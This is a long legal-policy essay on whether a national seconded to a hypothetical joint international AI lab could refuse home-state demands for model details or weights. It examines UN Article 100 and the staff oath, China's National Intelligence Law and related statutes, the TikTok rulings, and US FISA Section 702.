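# Home-state intelligence laws and the independence of international civil servants

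## What does an international civil servant promise, and why would a joint AI lab test it?

International civil servants work for the United Nations and similar bodies as lawyers, economists, inspectors and scientists, and in their work they answer only to the organization. Each is also a citizen of some state, and several states have laws that oblige citizens or companies to help with intelligence work. The two duties can conflict, and the conflict would probably be sharper than usual in a joint AI lab, a proposed laboratory where several states would develop advanced AI together with a shared staff.

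Suppose a government institute posts one of its researchers to a joint AI lab for three years and keeps her old job open, an arrangement known as secondment. In the second year, an official from her home state (the state of which she is a national) asks her to describe in writing how her colleagues trained the lab's newest model, what it can do and where it still fails. A few months later, the official asks for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. The official adds that the law at home requires citizens to help.

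Whether she may refuse depends on what she promised when she took the post, and also on what her government promised when it joined.

### Both halves of Article 100

The model for both promises is Article 100 of the UN Charter, the treaty that founded the United Nations in 1945. The article is in Chapter XV, which covers the Secretariat, the organization's permanent staff.

Paragraph 1 sets out the no-instructions rule for staff. In the performance of their duties, they "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government", nor from any other authority outside the organization. They must also "refrain from any action which might reflect on their position as international officials" who are responsible only to the organization. This second requirement matters in the researcher's case because the first covers only instructions about her duties. An official from home could argue that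 asking her to describe the lab's models is not such an instruction, since she can still train them exactly as the lab's director wishes. But the second requirement is wider, and someone who quietly supplies one government with the lab's work is hardly acting as an official responsible to the lab alone.

The UN has applied the duty to much smaller matters than model weights. A United Nations legal commentary on Article 100, covering practice in the mid- and late 1980s, describes a staff member who gave colleagues an unofficial early version of a government's proposal, without authorization and without telling them where it came from. The Secretary-General censured him in writing for letting himself become a channel of unauthorized communication between a delegation and the Secretariat. The staff member challenged the censure before the UN Administrative Tribunal. The censure is evidence of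 how strictly a Secretary-General has read the duty, but not of how a court would read it.

Under paragraph 2, each member state undertakes "to respect the exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and "not to seek to influence them" in carrying those responsibilities out. On this wording, a state breaches the undertaking even if its attempt to influence staff fails. If the researcher's home state belongs to a lab with such a clause, the official has arguably put the state in breach by asking, whatever she answers. But Article 100 sets no penalty for a breach and provides no procedure for complaining about one.

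That weakness showed in the same years, when, according to the United Nations commentary, the Secretary-General reported declining respect for officials' immunities, including arrests and detentions, and state interference in officials' contracts with their organizations. In 1986 he told the General Assembly's budget committee that a staff member would remain independent as long as he knew he was protected from interference and from "prosecution, loss of freedom or death". If so, independence depends on what the organization can do for a person under pressure as well as on a written promise.

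The Charter's rule on hiring affects who would be in the lab to receive such a request. Article 101(3) puts merit first, making the "paramount consideration" the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity, with due regard to recruiting from as wide a geographical area as possible. The General Assembly has endorsed the principle that no post is reserved exclusively for any member state, although specific recommendations in the 1980s for putting it into effect did not win consensus. A lab that adopted this merit rule could turn down a government's nominee in favour of a better researcher, but would also find it awkward to reject good researchers merely because their home state has an intrusive intelligence law.

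### The oath and the duty of discretion

Article 100 applies to staff as a body, and the oath makes the duty personal. The oath's wording appears in the United Nations' *Amendments to the Staff Regulations and Rules* (2023), a report in which the Secretary-General set out the full regulations for approval. New staff members promise in writing to exercise their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience" and to let only the organization's interests guide their conduct. They also promise "not to seek or accept instructions" about their duties from any government or other outside source. The edition in force, United Nations (2024), lists the amendments the Assembly later approved, none of which changes the oath.

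The Charter forbids staff to "receive" instructions, while the oath forbids staff to "accept" them. The oath's verb is more workable, because nobody can prevent a home-state official from issuing an instruction. On that reading, the researcher has broken no rule by being asked, and whether she breaks one depends on how she responds.

The provision on information may matter more for a scientist. Under regulation 1.2(i), staff may not communicate to "any Government, entity, person or any other source" non-public information that they know through their position, unless they do so in the normal course of their duties or with the Secretary-General's authorization. The duty continues after they leave. Under a rule like this, it makes no difference whether the official from home phrased the request as an instruction, a favour or a friendly question. The written description, the copied weights and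 a full debriefing at the institute a year after her return would all be breaches.

Under the rule, a government that wants to know what the lab has built can still legitimately ask the lab. The United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, a code for staff across the UN system, preserves the established practices by which secretariats share information with member states. The head of an organization may also ask a staff member to act as liaison with his or her own government, but staff have no authority to do so without such a request. Under the code, neither governments nor the organizations should put staff "in a position where their international and national loyalties may conflict". This is a recommendation in a code of conduct, and governments have not signed a commitment to follow it. FICSA, a federation of international civil servants' associations, reports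 that the General Assembly approved the current, revised standards with effect from 1 January 2026.

### Where the rule came from

The rule dates from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which adopted it instead of a system of officials on loan from their governments. Burley (2019), in *The independence of the international civil service, 1919-2019*, describes two schools of thought at the League's founding. Maurice Hankey, secretary to the British war cabinet, held the orthodox view that national foreign ministries should lend officials for limited periods and specific tasks, which was roughly the practice of the few international bodies that existed before 1914. Dag Hammarskjöld (1961), in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture he gave as UN Secretary-General, adds that Hankey's plan provided for nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, who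 would take turns serving the League's Council. Hankey declined the post of Secretary-General. Eric Drummond took it and built a single staff loyal to the League, though the League's founding treaty contained nothing on the staff's independence. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the Council, gave the classic statement of the idea in 1920: once appointed, staff were for the time being "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens". Staff regulations then barred them from seeking or receiving instructions from any government, and Article 100 later repeated that wording almost unchanged.

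Hammarskjöld gives two reasons why governments put into the Charter what the League had left to its staff regulations. The League's experience had shown that an independent staff could work, but the conduct of German and Italian Fascists had also shown that national pressure could weaken staff loyalty. The drafters therefore wanted an explicit obligation on both officials and governments. The United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, the United States and China, then under its Nationalist government, proposed the text, and the conference accepted it unanimously. A later proposal to require the consent of a candidate's government for appointments failed because most states thought it would create another route for political pressure.

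The drafters also foresaw something close to the researcher's problem. According to Hammarskjöld, they expected that an official's independent position might, in exceptional circumstances, clash with that of his or her own country, so they provided immunity for official acts in Article 105.

Some people have doubted that the promise can be kept. Hammarskjöld was answering a remark attributed to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, that there are neutral countries but no neutral men. He conceded much of this, but two weeks after the lecture he told a press conference that a person who is not neutral "can very well undertake and carry through neutral actions", and that doing so is a matter of integrity. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of bias, where the danger is the official's own convictions. It is less complete as an answer to coercion, because a researcher with complete integrity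 may still have parents, a pension and a job in the country whose official is applying the pressure.

### Career officials, seconded officials and delegates

A career official joins the organization individually and has no government employer to return to. A seconded official comes from a government or another employer for a fixed time, with a right to return. A government delegate works for the state throughout. Delegates sit on the organization's governing body, vote as their government instructs and report back to it. Taking instructions is central to their job, and Article 100(1) does not apply to them because it covers the Secretary-General and the staff.

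On paper, seconded officials are held to the same standard of independence as career officials. The United Nations standards of conduct state that international civil servants are in no sense representatives of governments, and that this "applies equally to those on secondment from Governments". The standards also tell staff not to accept supplementary payments from a government before, during or after an assignment if the payment relates to it. That would rule out salary top-ups, one common way of keeping a secondee attached to the old employer.

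In practice, a seconded official's position differs from a career official's because the home employer can still offer or withhold benefits such as promotion. A career official's home state may also apply its law to him or her abroad, but no ministry there decides the official's next promotion. In 1986 the Secretary-General took the view that independence rests on the official's sole responsibility to the Secretary-General and, through that office, to the international community, and not necessarily on a permanent appointment. Administrative tribunals, the courts that hear disputes between organizations and their staff, have had to decide how far secondment alters the official's rights.

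Some people work inside an organization without being its staff. The UN, for example, accepts "gratis personnel", whose services a donor provides, and gives them the status of experts on mission. Under the UN's *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), experts on mission must sign a declaration much like the staff oath, and their responsibilities are exclusively international. A joint AI lab will probably want people on loan, since much of the talent it needs already works for somebody else. The UN example suggests that the lab can extend the staff's promise to them if its rules do so expressly. If the lab calls its visiting researchers national representatives, or leaves their status vague, an official from their home state can say with some justification that they still work for the government that sent them.

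### Which organizations copy the rule

Article 100 binds the UN and its member states in their dealings with the UN's own staff. Other organizations have had to adopt the rule themselves, and many have. The International Court of Justice's *Staff Regulations for the Registry* (2023) apply the UN provisions to the staff who run the court's administration. In the *Staff Regulations* of the International Labour Organization's International Training Centre, officials undertake to act with the interests of the centre "alone in view", a phrase the League used a century ago.

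The rule would bind a new AI lab only if the lab's founding treaty or staff rules adopted it. Staff rules can impose the first half of Article 100, because an employer can tell its employees whose instructions to follow, but they cannot impose the second half, the duty on states to leave the staff alone, because a lab cannot bind a government. States have to agree to that duty themselves, so a lab that only copied the oath into its contracts would place the whole burden on its researchers.

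### What form a joint AI lab might take

Proposals for a joint AI lab mainly take three forms. In the first, states would set up a treaty organization like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The founding treaty could contain both halves of Article 100 and give staff immunity for official acts. In the second, states would own a company together. Urenco, a uranium-enrichment firm that the British and Dutch states own with German utilities, is a partial precedent. Company employees ordinarily work under national employment law and have no immunity. A no-instructions clause in their contracts would be a private promise, and the shareholder governments would have no matching obligation to them unless a separate treaty created one.

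The third form is a partnership between the United States and its allies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that a public-private partnership of this kind carry out frontier training runs, which train the largest AI models yet. The partners would start with an agreed pilot project, then increase investment and merge other projects into it, and finally make agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one led by large technology companies or a single state, and that access to advanced chips would give partners a reason to join. Belfield assumes that training will keep getting more expensive until only the richest companies and states can afford it, and accepts that significant algorithmic improvements, among other things, would make the scheme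 much less compelling.

An allied partnership would exclude nationals of rival states, at least at first, and so avoid the case that most worries Western governments, but it would not remove the conflict of duties. Allies have intelligence services too, and each would have its own reasons to want to know what the shared lab can do before the others tell it. Belfield expects that companies may need advice and support from their own state's security agencies to protect model weights against the most capable attackers. If a joint lab took the same help from its leading partner, that partner would be in a delicate position, because its agencies would be protecting a lab where its own nationals had promised to take no instructions from their government.

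A purely national project would not have the problem in this form, because its staff would serve one state and have no international duty that could conflict with that service. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario of this kind, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide.

No joint AI lab is publicly known to exist as of December 2026. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, is a body for cooperation between governments, not a shared laboratory. The researcher's case is therefore hypothetical, but the motives behind it are ordinary. When Belfield was writing in September 2024, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates or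 insiders. A government that wants to steal a model has reason to approach an insider with access to the weights. Even a government that doesn't may want the description. Barnett and Scher discuss a world in which states hold back one another's AI programmes by threatening sabotage, and note that this is stable only if each state can see much of what the others are doing. A researcher on secondment could provide that information.

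### Four meanings of "lawfully refuse"

If the researcher declines both requests, her refusal may be lawful under one body of law and unlawful under another.

Her position is clearest under the organization's rules. If the lab has adopted provisions like the UN's, she has a duty to refuse, and handing over the description would be misconduct for which the lab could discipline or dismiss her. She should probably report the approach as well. Under the UN standards, staff should already consult their supervisors when they think a host country's instructions threaten their independence, and a demand from her home state is at least as serious. If the lab disciplined her wrongly, she could seek a remedy from an administrative tribunal, provided the lab had accepted its jurisdiction.

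International law mainly governs what states owe to each other and to the organization. A home state that has accepted something like Article 100(2) may not try to influence the civil servant, so its demand is wrongful and her refusal is consistent with what the state agreed to. This does not necessarily let her enforce the treaty, because the complaint belongs first to the organization and perhaps to the other members. A state has made no such promise if it never joined the lab or if the lab's treaty does not include one.

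The third body of law is that of the host state, where the lab is located. Copying the weights for a foreign government could well be a crime there, as theft of trade secrets or as espionage, and refusing would then be the only lawful course. International staff have functional immunity, which protects them from legal process for acts done in an official capacity, but it belongs to the organization and only the organization can waive it. Smuggling out a model for one's own government is hard to describe as an official act. Under the UN regulations, immunities also "furnish no excuse" for failing to observe the laws of the state where staff are located. But host-state law can also make refusal harder, because the host has intelligence laws of its own and is the home state of any researcher who is its national.

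The researcher's oath is hardest to reconcile with the law of her home state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens as well as organizations to assist with intelligence work, while Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires communications providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Her position under any such law depends on whether it exempts nationals who serve an international organization and, if it does not, whether a court at home would let her rely on the lab's treaty. The United Nations' *Duties, Obligations and Privileges*, a page for its staff, lists the suspension of "any national service obligations" among the conditions of the job. That phrase usually suggests military call-up, and applying it to a duty to help an intelligence service would take some argument. Without some kind of exception, the researcher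 could keep her oath, respect the treaty and obey the host state's criminal law, and still have committed an offence in the country she returns to after her secondment.

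## What can Chinese law require of a Chinese national on an international staff?

If the researcher at the joint AI lab is a Chinese national, the official who tells her that the law requires citizens to help probably means the National Intelligence Law. The standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted it on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. It was the country's first public law on intelligence work. It obliges every citizen to help with that work, with no exception for those who serve an international organization. It is much less clear about how an agency must ask for help and what can happen to a citizen who simply declines.

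The official Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), has 32 articles and includes an amendment of 27 April 2018. The amendment was part of a package that changed six laws, and it did not change citizens' duties. The original wording is available in a rough English version, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). The only visible difference between the two texts is in Article 24, which now includes the departments for veterans' affairs and medical insurance among the bodies that must help resettle people who have assisted intelligence work. The 2018 text was still current in March 2026, according to JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法（仮訳）* (2026), a translation by Japan's trade promotion organization.

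### The duty to help and the power to ask

Article 7 obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law" (依法), and to keep secret whatever they know of it. The duty attaches to citizenship, so it applies regardless of the researcher's employer or oath. The article contains no territorial limit, and *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson 2025), a brief for Sweden's national China centre, concludes that the law covers Chinese citizens who live abroad. A second passport may not help either, because China does not recognise dual nationality. The brief gives the example of Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who, according to the Chinese authorities, has resumed his Chinese citizenship.

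Article 14 gives the intelligence arms of the state security organs, the police and the military a power corresponding to the duty. When they carry out intelligence work lawfully, they may ask the relevant state bodies, organizations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. The verb for "ask", 要求, can mean either "request" or "demand". Translators differ over which to use, and their choice affects how threatening the article sounds in English.

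Article 14 does not require a written order, a senior officer's approval or a judge's warrant. By contrast, Article 15 requires a strict approval procedure for technical surveillance, and Article 16 requires officers to get approval and show identification before they enter restricted premises, question people or take away files. An officer who formally questioned the researcher during her home leave in Beijing would therefore have to follow some procedure, but one who asked her over dinner in the host state for a written description of the lab's models could rely on Article 14, where the only limits are the words "lawfully" and "necessary".

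Under Chinese law, the researcher could not object that Chinese agencies have no right to operate abroad, because Article 10 authorises them to work inside and outside China, using whatever methods, means and channels the work requires. The Chinese text requires them to use these methods in accordance with law, a qualifier that appears in JETRO's translation but not in the rough English version. Article 10 imposes no duty on the researcher and gives the officer no authority in the host state, where the officer cannot lawfully search or detain anyone and may be committing a crime by asking for her cooperation.

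The researcher might get more help from Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and to protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organizations. The lab is an organization with a strong interest in keeping its model weights secret, but Article 8 contains no test for weighing that interest against the state's need for intelligence. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or to disclose commercial secrets. The ban on disclosure covers secrets they already hold, so it would not obviously stop them from collecting new ones.

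The lab itself might also owe the duty. The law does not define "organization". A May 2017 draft named enterprises and social groups separately, but the final text dropped them. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, an early analysis by a specialist in Chinese internal security, treats the deletion as a softening that may bring foreign businesses little practical relief. Carlsson reads it as a deliberate choice to cover every kind of organization. On Carlsson's reading, the law applies to foreign companies established in China but not to their parent companies abroad, and it can apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents. If so, a joint lab on Chinese territory would fall under Article 7 unless its founding treaty excluded it. A lab set up as a company could be covered anywhere if a Chinese parent company controlled it.

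### What follows a refusal

Article 28 penalizes anyone who breaks the law by obstructing the intelligence agencies or their officers in lawful intelligence work. The agency can recommend that the person's work unit discipline them. Alternatively, the state security organs or the police can issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. Obstruction that amounts to a crime carries criminal liability.

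The law does not define obstruction or, as Tanner points out, distinguish it from a mere failure to support, assist or cooperate. The ordinary meaning of the word would cover warning the target of an operation but not declining to write a report. A citizen cannot safely rely on that meaning, however, because the state security organs that run intelligence work also decide whether to detain someone for obstruction.

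Article 7 clearly requires help with intelligence, but whether a person can be penalized for quietly refusing depends on how widely an agency interprets one undefined word. It is therefore uncertain whether the law imposes compelled assistance in the full sense, meaning help with intelligence that a law requires under threat of penalty.

The mildest sanction in Article 28, discipline by a person's work unit on an intelligence agency's recommendation, may be the most realistic one for a secondee. A joint AI lab would hardly punish a researcher for keeping her oath, but her institute in China is also a work unit, and it decides what job she returns to. The agency could recommend discipline there without having to detain her or explain itself to the lab.

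Tanner also finds no provision that allows people to refuse to answer an intelligence officer's questions. China's Criminal Procedure Law obliges people under questioning to answer truthfully and gives them no right to silence, and Tanner considers it unclear whether the same now holds for intelligence inquiries. The intelligence law also provides no way to suspend an improper request or challenge it in court. Article 27 gives individuals and organizations a right to report officers who exceed their powers, and it forbids retaliation against those who do so. Tanner suspects that companies, at least, may have to bring such complaints to the intelligence agencies themselves. This remedy is for abuse, and a polite request within the terms of Article 14 is not obviously an abuse.

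The researcher may take a greater legal risk by reporting the request than by refusing it. Article 7 obliges her to keep intelligence work secret, and under Article 29, disclosing state secrets connected with that work carries the same range of sanctions as obstruction. An agency would probably classify its interest in a particular foreign model. The lab may well expect her to report the approach, since it would otherwise be unaware that a government is trying to obtain its models. But if she declines the request and tells the lab's director, she may have committed an offence that the law describes more clearly than refusal. A lab that relies on its staff to report approaches should expect its Chinese nationals to have a strong legal reason not to.

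### Recruitment and reward

The law treats a standing arrangement differently from a single request. Article 12 allows agencies, following the relevant state rules, to establish "cooperative relationships" with individuals and organizations and entrust work to them. This wording suggests agreement, and the article sets no penalty for refusing. If the official wanted a monthly report for the rest of the researcher's secondment, she could argue that he was proposing such a relationship and that she was free to decline. The argument is reasonable, but it could fail because the article does not expressly require consent and the official could invoke the general duty in Article 7.

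Several articles offer inducements. Article 9 promises commendations and rewards for major contributions. Article 23 requires the state to protect or rescue people who are in danger because they, or a close relative, cooperated with an agency. Article 25 provides compensation for injury, death and loss of property. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, treats these provisions as a possible sign that Chinese agencies intend to look after their sources better. It notes that there was no public example of a Chinese service helping an agent to escape prosecution.

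For a researcher on secondment, the most relevant inducement is Article 24, which promises a suitable placement to people who have contributed to intelligence work and need one. State-owned enterprises and public institutions must help arrange it. A researcher whose international career ended because the lab discovered her intelligence work could therefore expect the state to find her a post, perhaps at the institute that sent her.

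### The related security laws

Two years before the intelligence law, China adopted a broader statute, the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), available in DigiChina's translation. Article 77 requires all citizens and organizations to report clues about acts that harm national security, provide truthful evidence of such acts, keep state secrets, and give the state security organs, the police and the military the support and assistance they need. Article 24 extends national security to independent innovation in strategic technologies, which is broad enough to include AI research.

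The National Security Law also narrows the gap left by the word "obstruction" in the intelligence law, because Article 13 makes individuals and organizations legally liable for failing to perform their national security duties, whether or not they obstruct anyone. But the article sets no penalty itself, referring only to liability "according to the law", so an authority that wanted to punish a plain refusal would still need to find a sanction elsewhere. Citizens do have some protection, however. Article 82 lets them complain about unlawful acts by officials, and Article 83 allows special measures that restrict their rights only as far as national security actually requires.

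China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, affects what the researcher may give to the lab more than what she must give to her home state. Article 4 defines espionage to include illegally providing state secrets, intelligence or any other document, data or material related to national security (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023, English translation). A Chinese researcher who brought her institute's unpublished training methods to the lab could come close to meeting that definition, even if her institute had sent her there to collaborate.

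The law on state secrets, revised in 2024, adds to the same risk. According to Carlsson, it introduced a category of "work secrets", which are not sensitive enough to be state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. A scientist from a state institute will know many things that might fit this description. Both laws are broad enough to give the authorities something to accuse her of if she proves uncooperative after working closely with foreigners for three years, though neither orders her to pass on what the lab is doing.

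Neither the National Intelligence Law nor the National Security Law exempts the staff of international organizations. Carlsson's survey of all four statutes mentions no exemption in the other two, but it is a short brief, so the omission is weaker evidence than the text of the laws would be. A treaty could still provide an exemption, subject to any reservations China made when it joined.

### Offensive, defensive or merely lawful?

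Specialists disagree about how much the intelligence law changed. Tanner argues that its drafters were trying to move citizens' legal obligations from intelligence "defense" to "offense". The Counter-Espionage Law, as it stood in 2017, obliged organizations to prevent and stop spying against China, whereas the intelligence law obliges organizations and citizens to help China gather intelligence.

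Gu Bin, a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, defended the law in the *Financial Times*. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) quotes him as accepting that Article 7 obliges citizens to support intelligence work, but insisting that it "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that such work must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, also reads the statute more cautiously than Tanner does and emphasizes the phrase "in accordance with law".

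On the scope of intelligence work, Tanner has a stronger argument than Gu. The best textual support for Gu is Article 11, which directs the agencies to gather intelligence about acts that harm China's national security and interests, so that the state can prevent, stop and punish them. It covers acts that foreigners carry out, direct or fund, or collude in with people inside China. That task is defensive, but Article 11 does not confine the agencies to it, and Article 2 states a wider purpose. Under Article 2, intelligence work is to inform major national decisions as well as guard against risks, and the interests it serves include sustainable economic and social development. A government deciding how much to invest in computing power would find a description of the joint lab's newest model very useful, and Article 2 covers intelligence for that purpose whether or not the lab threatens anybody.

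Even if Gu's reading were correct, it would give the researcher little protection. An official could argue that an advanced AI model partly controlled by rival states endangers China's security, and that finding out what it can do is defensive.

The phrase "in accordance with law", which appears in Articles 7, 10 and 14, is harder to assess. It could mean that citizens owe only the help that a more specific law requires. Article 7's placement supports this reading, because it is in the chapter of general principles, where Chinese statutes often state aims that later rules fill in. But Article 14 weighs against it, because it is in the chapter on the agencies' powers and allows them to ask for help directly. The phrase could also mean that the agencies must act within their own legal authority. In that case, the researcher could refuse an officer who was acting on personal initiative, but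 not one who had proper instructions.

She would also have trouble telling these two officers apart. Several articles refer to "relevant state regulations", and Tanner expected officials might keep any implementing rules secret or circulate them only internally. If they did, a citizen could not easily show that a request broke those rules.

*The Diplomat* takes Gu's defence as an admission that Chinese citizens must spy on one another, and recalls the Cultural Revolution, when neighbours and relatives informed on people whom the Red Guards then attacked. But Gu conceded only a duty to support intelligence work, which is not the same as a duty to inform on neighbours. The history is a poor guide to what an officer may lawfully ask of a scientist abroad. It better supports *The Diplomat*'s other point, that under Mao the state obtained this kind of cooperation without needing to write the obligation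 into law.

### How foreign courts and regulators have read the law

The best-known foreign rulings concern TikTok, the video platform whose parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China. In January 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Act of Congress that required ByteDance to sell the platform or see it banned in the United States (*TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General*, 2025). The Court described ByteDance as subject to Chinese laws that require it to "assist or cooperate" with the government's intelligence work and give the government power to access private data the company holds.

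This statement is firm and comes from a high court, but it is weak authority on what Chinese law means. Its cited source is a report by the US House of Representatives. The justices were deciding whether Congress had violated the right to free speech, so they did not need to decide what counts as obstruction or what "in accordance with law" adds. They were also describing a company with a large business in China, which the Chinese government can pressure in ways that do not apply to an individual abroad.

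The Irish case covered Chinese law in more detail, though mostly at second hand. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) examined TikTok's practice of letting staff in China view European users' data remotely. Under EU law, a company may send personal data to a country such as China only if the data will have protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU, and the company must verify this. TikTok acknowledged in its own assessment that parts of the Chinese legal framework rule out a finding of equivalence. The laws it considered included the National Intelligence Law. The commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed the protection the data would receive, and ordered it to suspend the transfers.

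The researcher might want to use TikTok's argument that Chinese law is territorial, and that the authorities cannot lawfully compel people and organizations in China to hand over data stored outside the country. The commission replied that when an employee in China opens a file remotely, a computer in China processes the data. If TikTok's argument is right, model weights on a server in the host state have some legal protection, but they may lose it once the researcher logs in from China on home leave. The argument also covers only stored data, so it would do little to protect what she knows, which is what the official asked for first.

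TikTok appealed, and the Irish High Court gave judgment in June 2026. *The TikTok Decision* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the court upheld the findings of infringement. The court held that the commission did not need to examine Chinese law independently, because a shortcoming in the company's own assessment was enough. It also found that the commission had been wrong to refuse to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law. It cancelled the corrective orders and told the commission to reconsider them. The case establishes that a company must be able to show that its data is safe from Chinese law, but does not settle how far that law reaches.

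Security agencies have been more willing to discuss individuals. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in a bulletin that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist with intelligence efforts. The center's job of warning companies about espionage gives it reason to read the laws broadly, yet it wrote "may" and discussed employees in China. None of these bodies addressed the case of a Chinese citizen who works abroad for an international organization under an oath to take no instructions.

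### Pressure that needs no statute

The law's exact wording may matter less in practice than the long dispute over it suggests. Carlsson thinks the law confirmed existing practice and made little difference to Chinese citizens, who find it hard to resist the authorities because of how power works in a party-state rather than because of any particular article. The Canadian paper likewise concludes that the law made explicit what the agencies had long done.

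Party discipline is one source of that power. A researcher senior enough to be sent to a joint lab may well belong to the Communist Party, which can investigate, demote or expel her under its own rules without showing that she broke any law. The authorities can also detain people who hold international office, as they did Meng Hongwei in 2018 while he was president of Interpol. A secondee's employer has power over her too, as the Chinese verbatim reporters at the UN learned in the dispute that reached the UN Administrative Tribunal in 1990.

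The Chinese state also controls travel. Article 33 of the revised Counter-Espionage Law deals with bans on leaving China. An exit ban cannot affect the researcher while she is at the lab, but she could face one whenever she visits home, and three years is a long time to stay away from family. She also needs China to renew her passport if it expires during the secondment, and without a valid one she may have trouble keeping her right to live in the host state.

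Controls of this kind already affect people who work on AI. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. Soon afterwards *The Information* reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. A government this worried about what its researchers might disclose on a short trip would presumably choose carefully whom it sent to a shared laboratory for three years, and might prefer people with strong reasons to come back.

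Those reasons are often family and property. Carlsson notes that people outside China can be vulnerable through relatives or assets there, and that this makes citizenship less important in practice. A colleague at the lab who gave up Chinese nationality has no obligations under Article 7, but if her parents still live in China, an official can pressure her in much the same way.

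## What can the United States and its allies require of their nationals?

The United States appears to have no statute like Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which imposes a general duty on citizens to assist intelligence agencies. American law mostly compels help from whoever holds communications or data, such as a telephone company or a cloud provider, and the holder's nationality matters little. An American who trains models at a joint AI lab and controls nothing except her own knowledge could usually refuse a US official's request for help without breaking any law.

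One exception is the Walsh Act of 1926, which lets a federal court subpoena a US national in a foreign country to testify or produce a document, and fine anyone who ignores the subpoena up to $100,000. A grand jury investigating the theft of American trade secrets might use this power to question her about the lab. Since 2001, prosecutors have been able to share grand jury material that involves foreign intelligence with intelligence officials. But the court must find that the evidence is necessary in the interest of justice, and an agency can't get a subpoena just to learn how good the lab's newest model is, because it would have no case in which to request one.

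### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the best-known American power to compel help with surveillance. Congress added it in 2008 so that agencies would not need a separate court order for each foreign target. Its legal status changed in June 2026, but the procedure still operates.

The procedure starts with a yearly certification, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. In it, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence set out how the agencies will choose targets, limit what they keep about Americans and search what they have collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, reviews these procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The agencies choose the targets without the court's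 approval, usually by telephone number or email address. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a round-up by the news site anoni.net, reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

The government then serves a directive on a company that carries or stores the target's communications. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2022), the government may direct a provider to "immediately provide the government with assistance". The provider must help in a way that keeps the collection secret. The government pays for the work, and the law protects the provider from lawsuits by its customers.

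A provider that objects can ask the surveillance court to modify the directive or set it aside. If it refuses to comply instead, the government can ask the court to order compliance, and defying that order is contempt. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits on Section 702, puts the likely fines at $250,000 a day or more. A researcher whose messages the agencies collected would have no part in this process and would probably never learn of the collection. Neither would the lab if the directive went to its email supplier.

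### Which providers the law covers

Section 702 applies only to an "electronic communication service provider". For years that meant, roughly, telephone companies, email services, cloud companies and other communications businesses with access to their customers' messages. Then a company that had received a directive argued that it was not a provider. The surveillance court agreed in 2022, and the appeal court above it agreed in 2023, at least for part of the company's service (ZwillGen, *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702*, 2023). The published rulings conceal what the company does, but the *New York Times* later reported that the dispute concerned a data centre.

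Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. The wording appears in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, along with exceptions for places that are primarily hotels or other public accommodation, homes, community facilities or restaurants. The definition also covers a provider's officers, employees and agents, and the 2024 act added "custodian" to that list.

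Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, complained in testimony to Congress that the change let the government demand help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organizations. The Justice Department had promised in 2024 to use the new wording only against the type of provider in the court case. That promise gives some reassurance about officials' intentions, but it does not narrow the text, and a later administration could drop it.

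The clause on employees and custodians matters most for a lab's staff. On its face, it allows the government to serve a directive on the technician who looks after a server as well as on the company that owns it. The technician would then have to assist and keep the directive secret, or risk being held in contempt. A researcher who trains models would not have these obligations unless she also had access to the equipment that carries or stores her colleagues' communications, as she might in a small lab.

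### Would a joint AI lab be a provider?

A lab in the United States would probably count as an electronic communication service provider. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes in a study of the definition that courts have treated employers who give their staff email as covered. The lab would also run servers and internal networks, so the 2024 wording would probably apply even if the older wording did not. A founding treaty could override this by giving the lab immunity from legal process or protecting its archives.

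Even so, the government could not use a Section 702 directive to collect everything in the building. The target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. A French researcher at a lab in California therefore can't lawfully be targeted while she is there, but she could become a target when she visits home in Paris. Her American colleague can't be a target in either place, though the agencies may collect her messages if she writes to a target.

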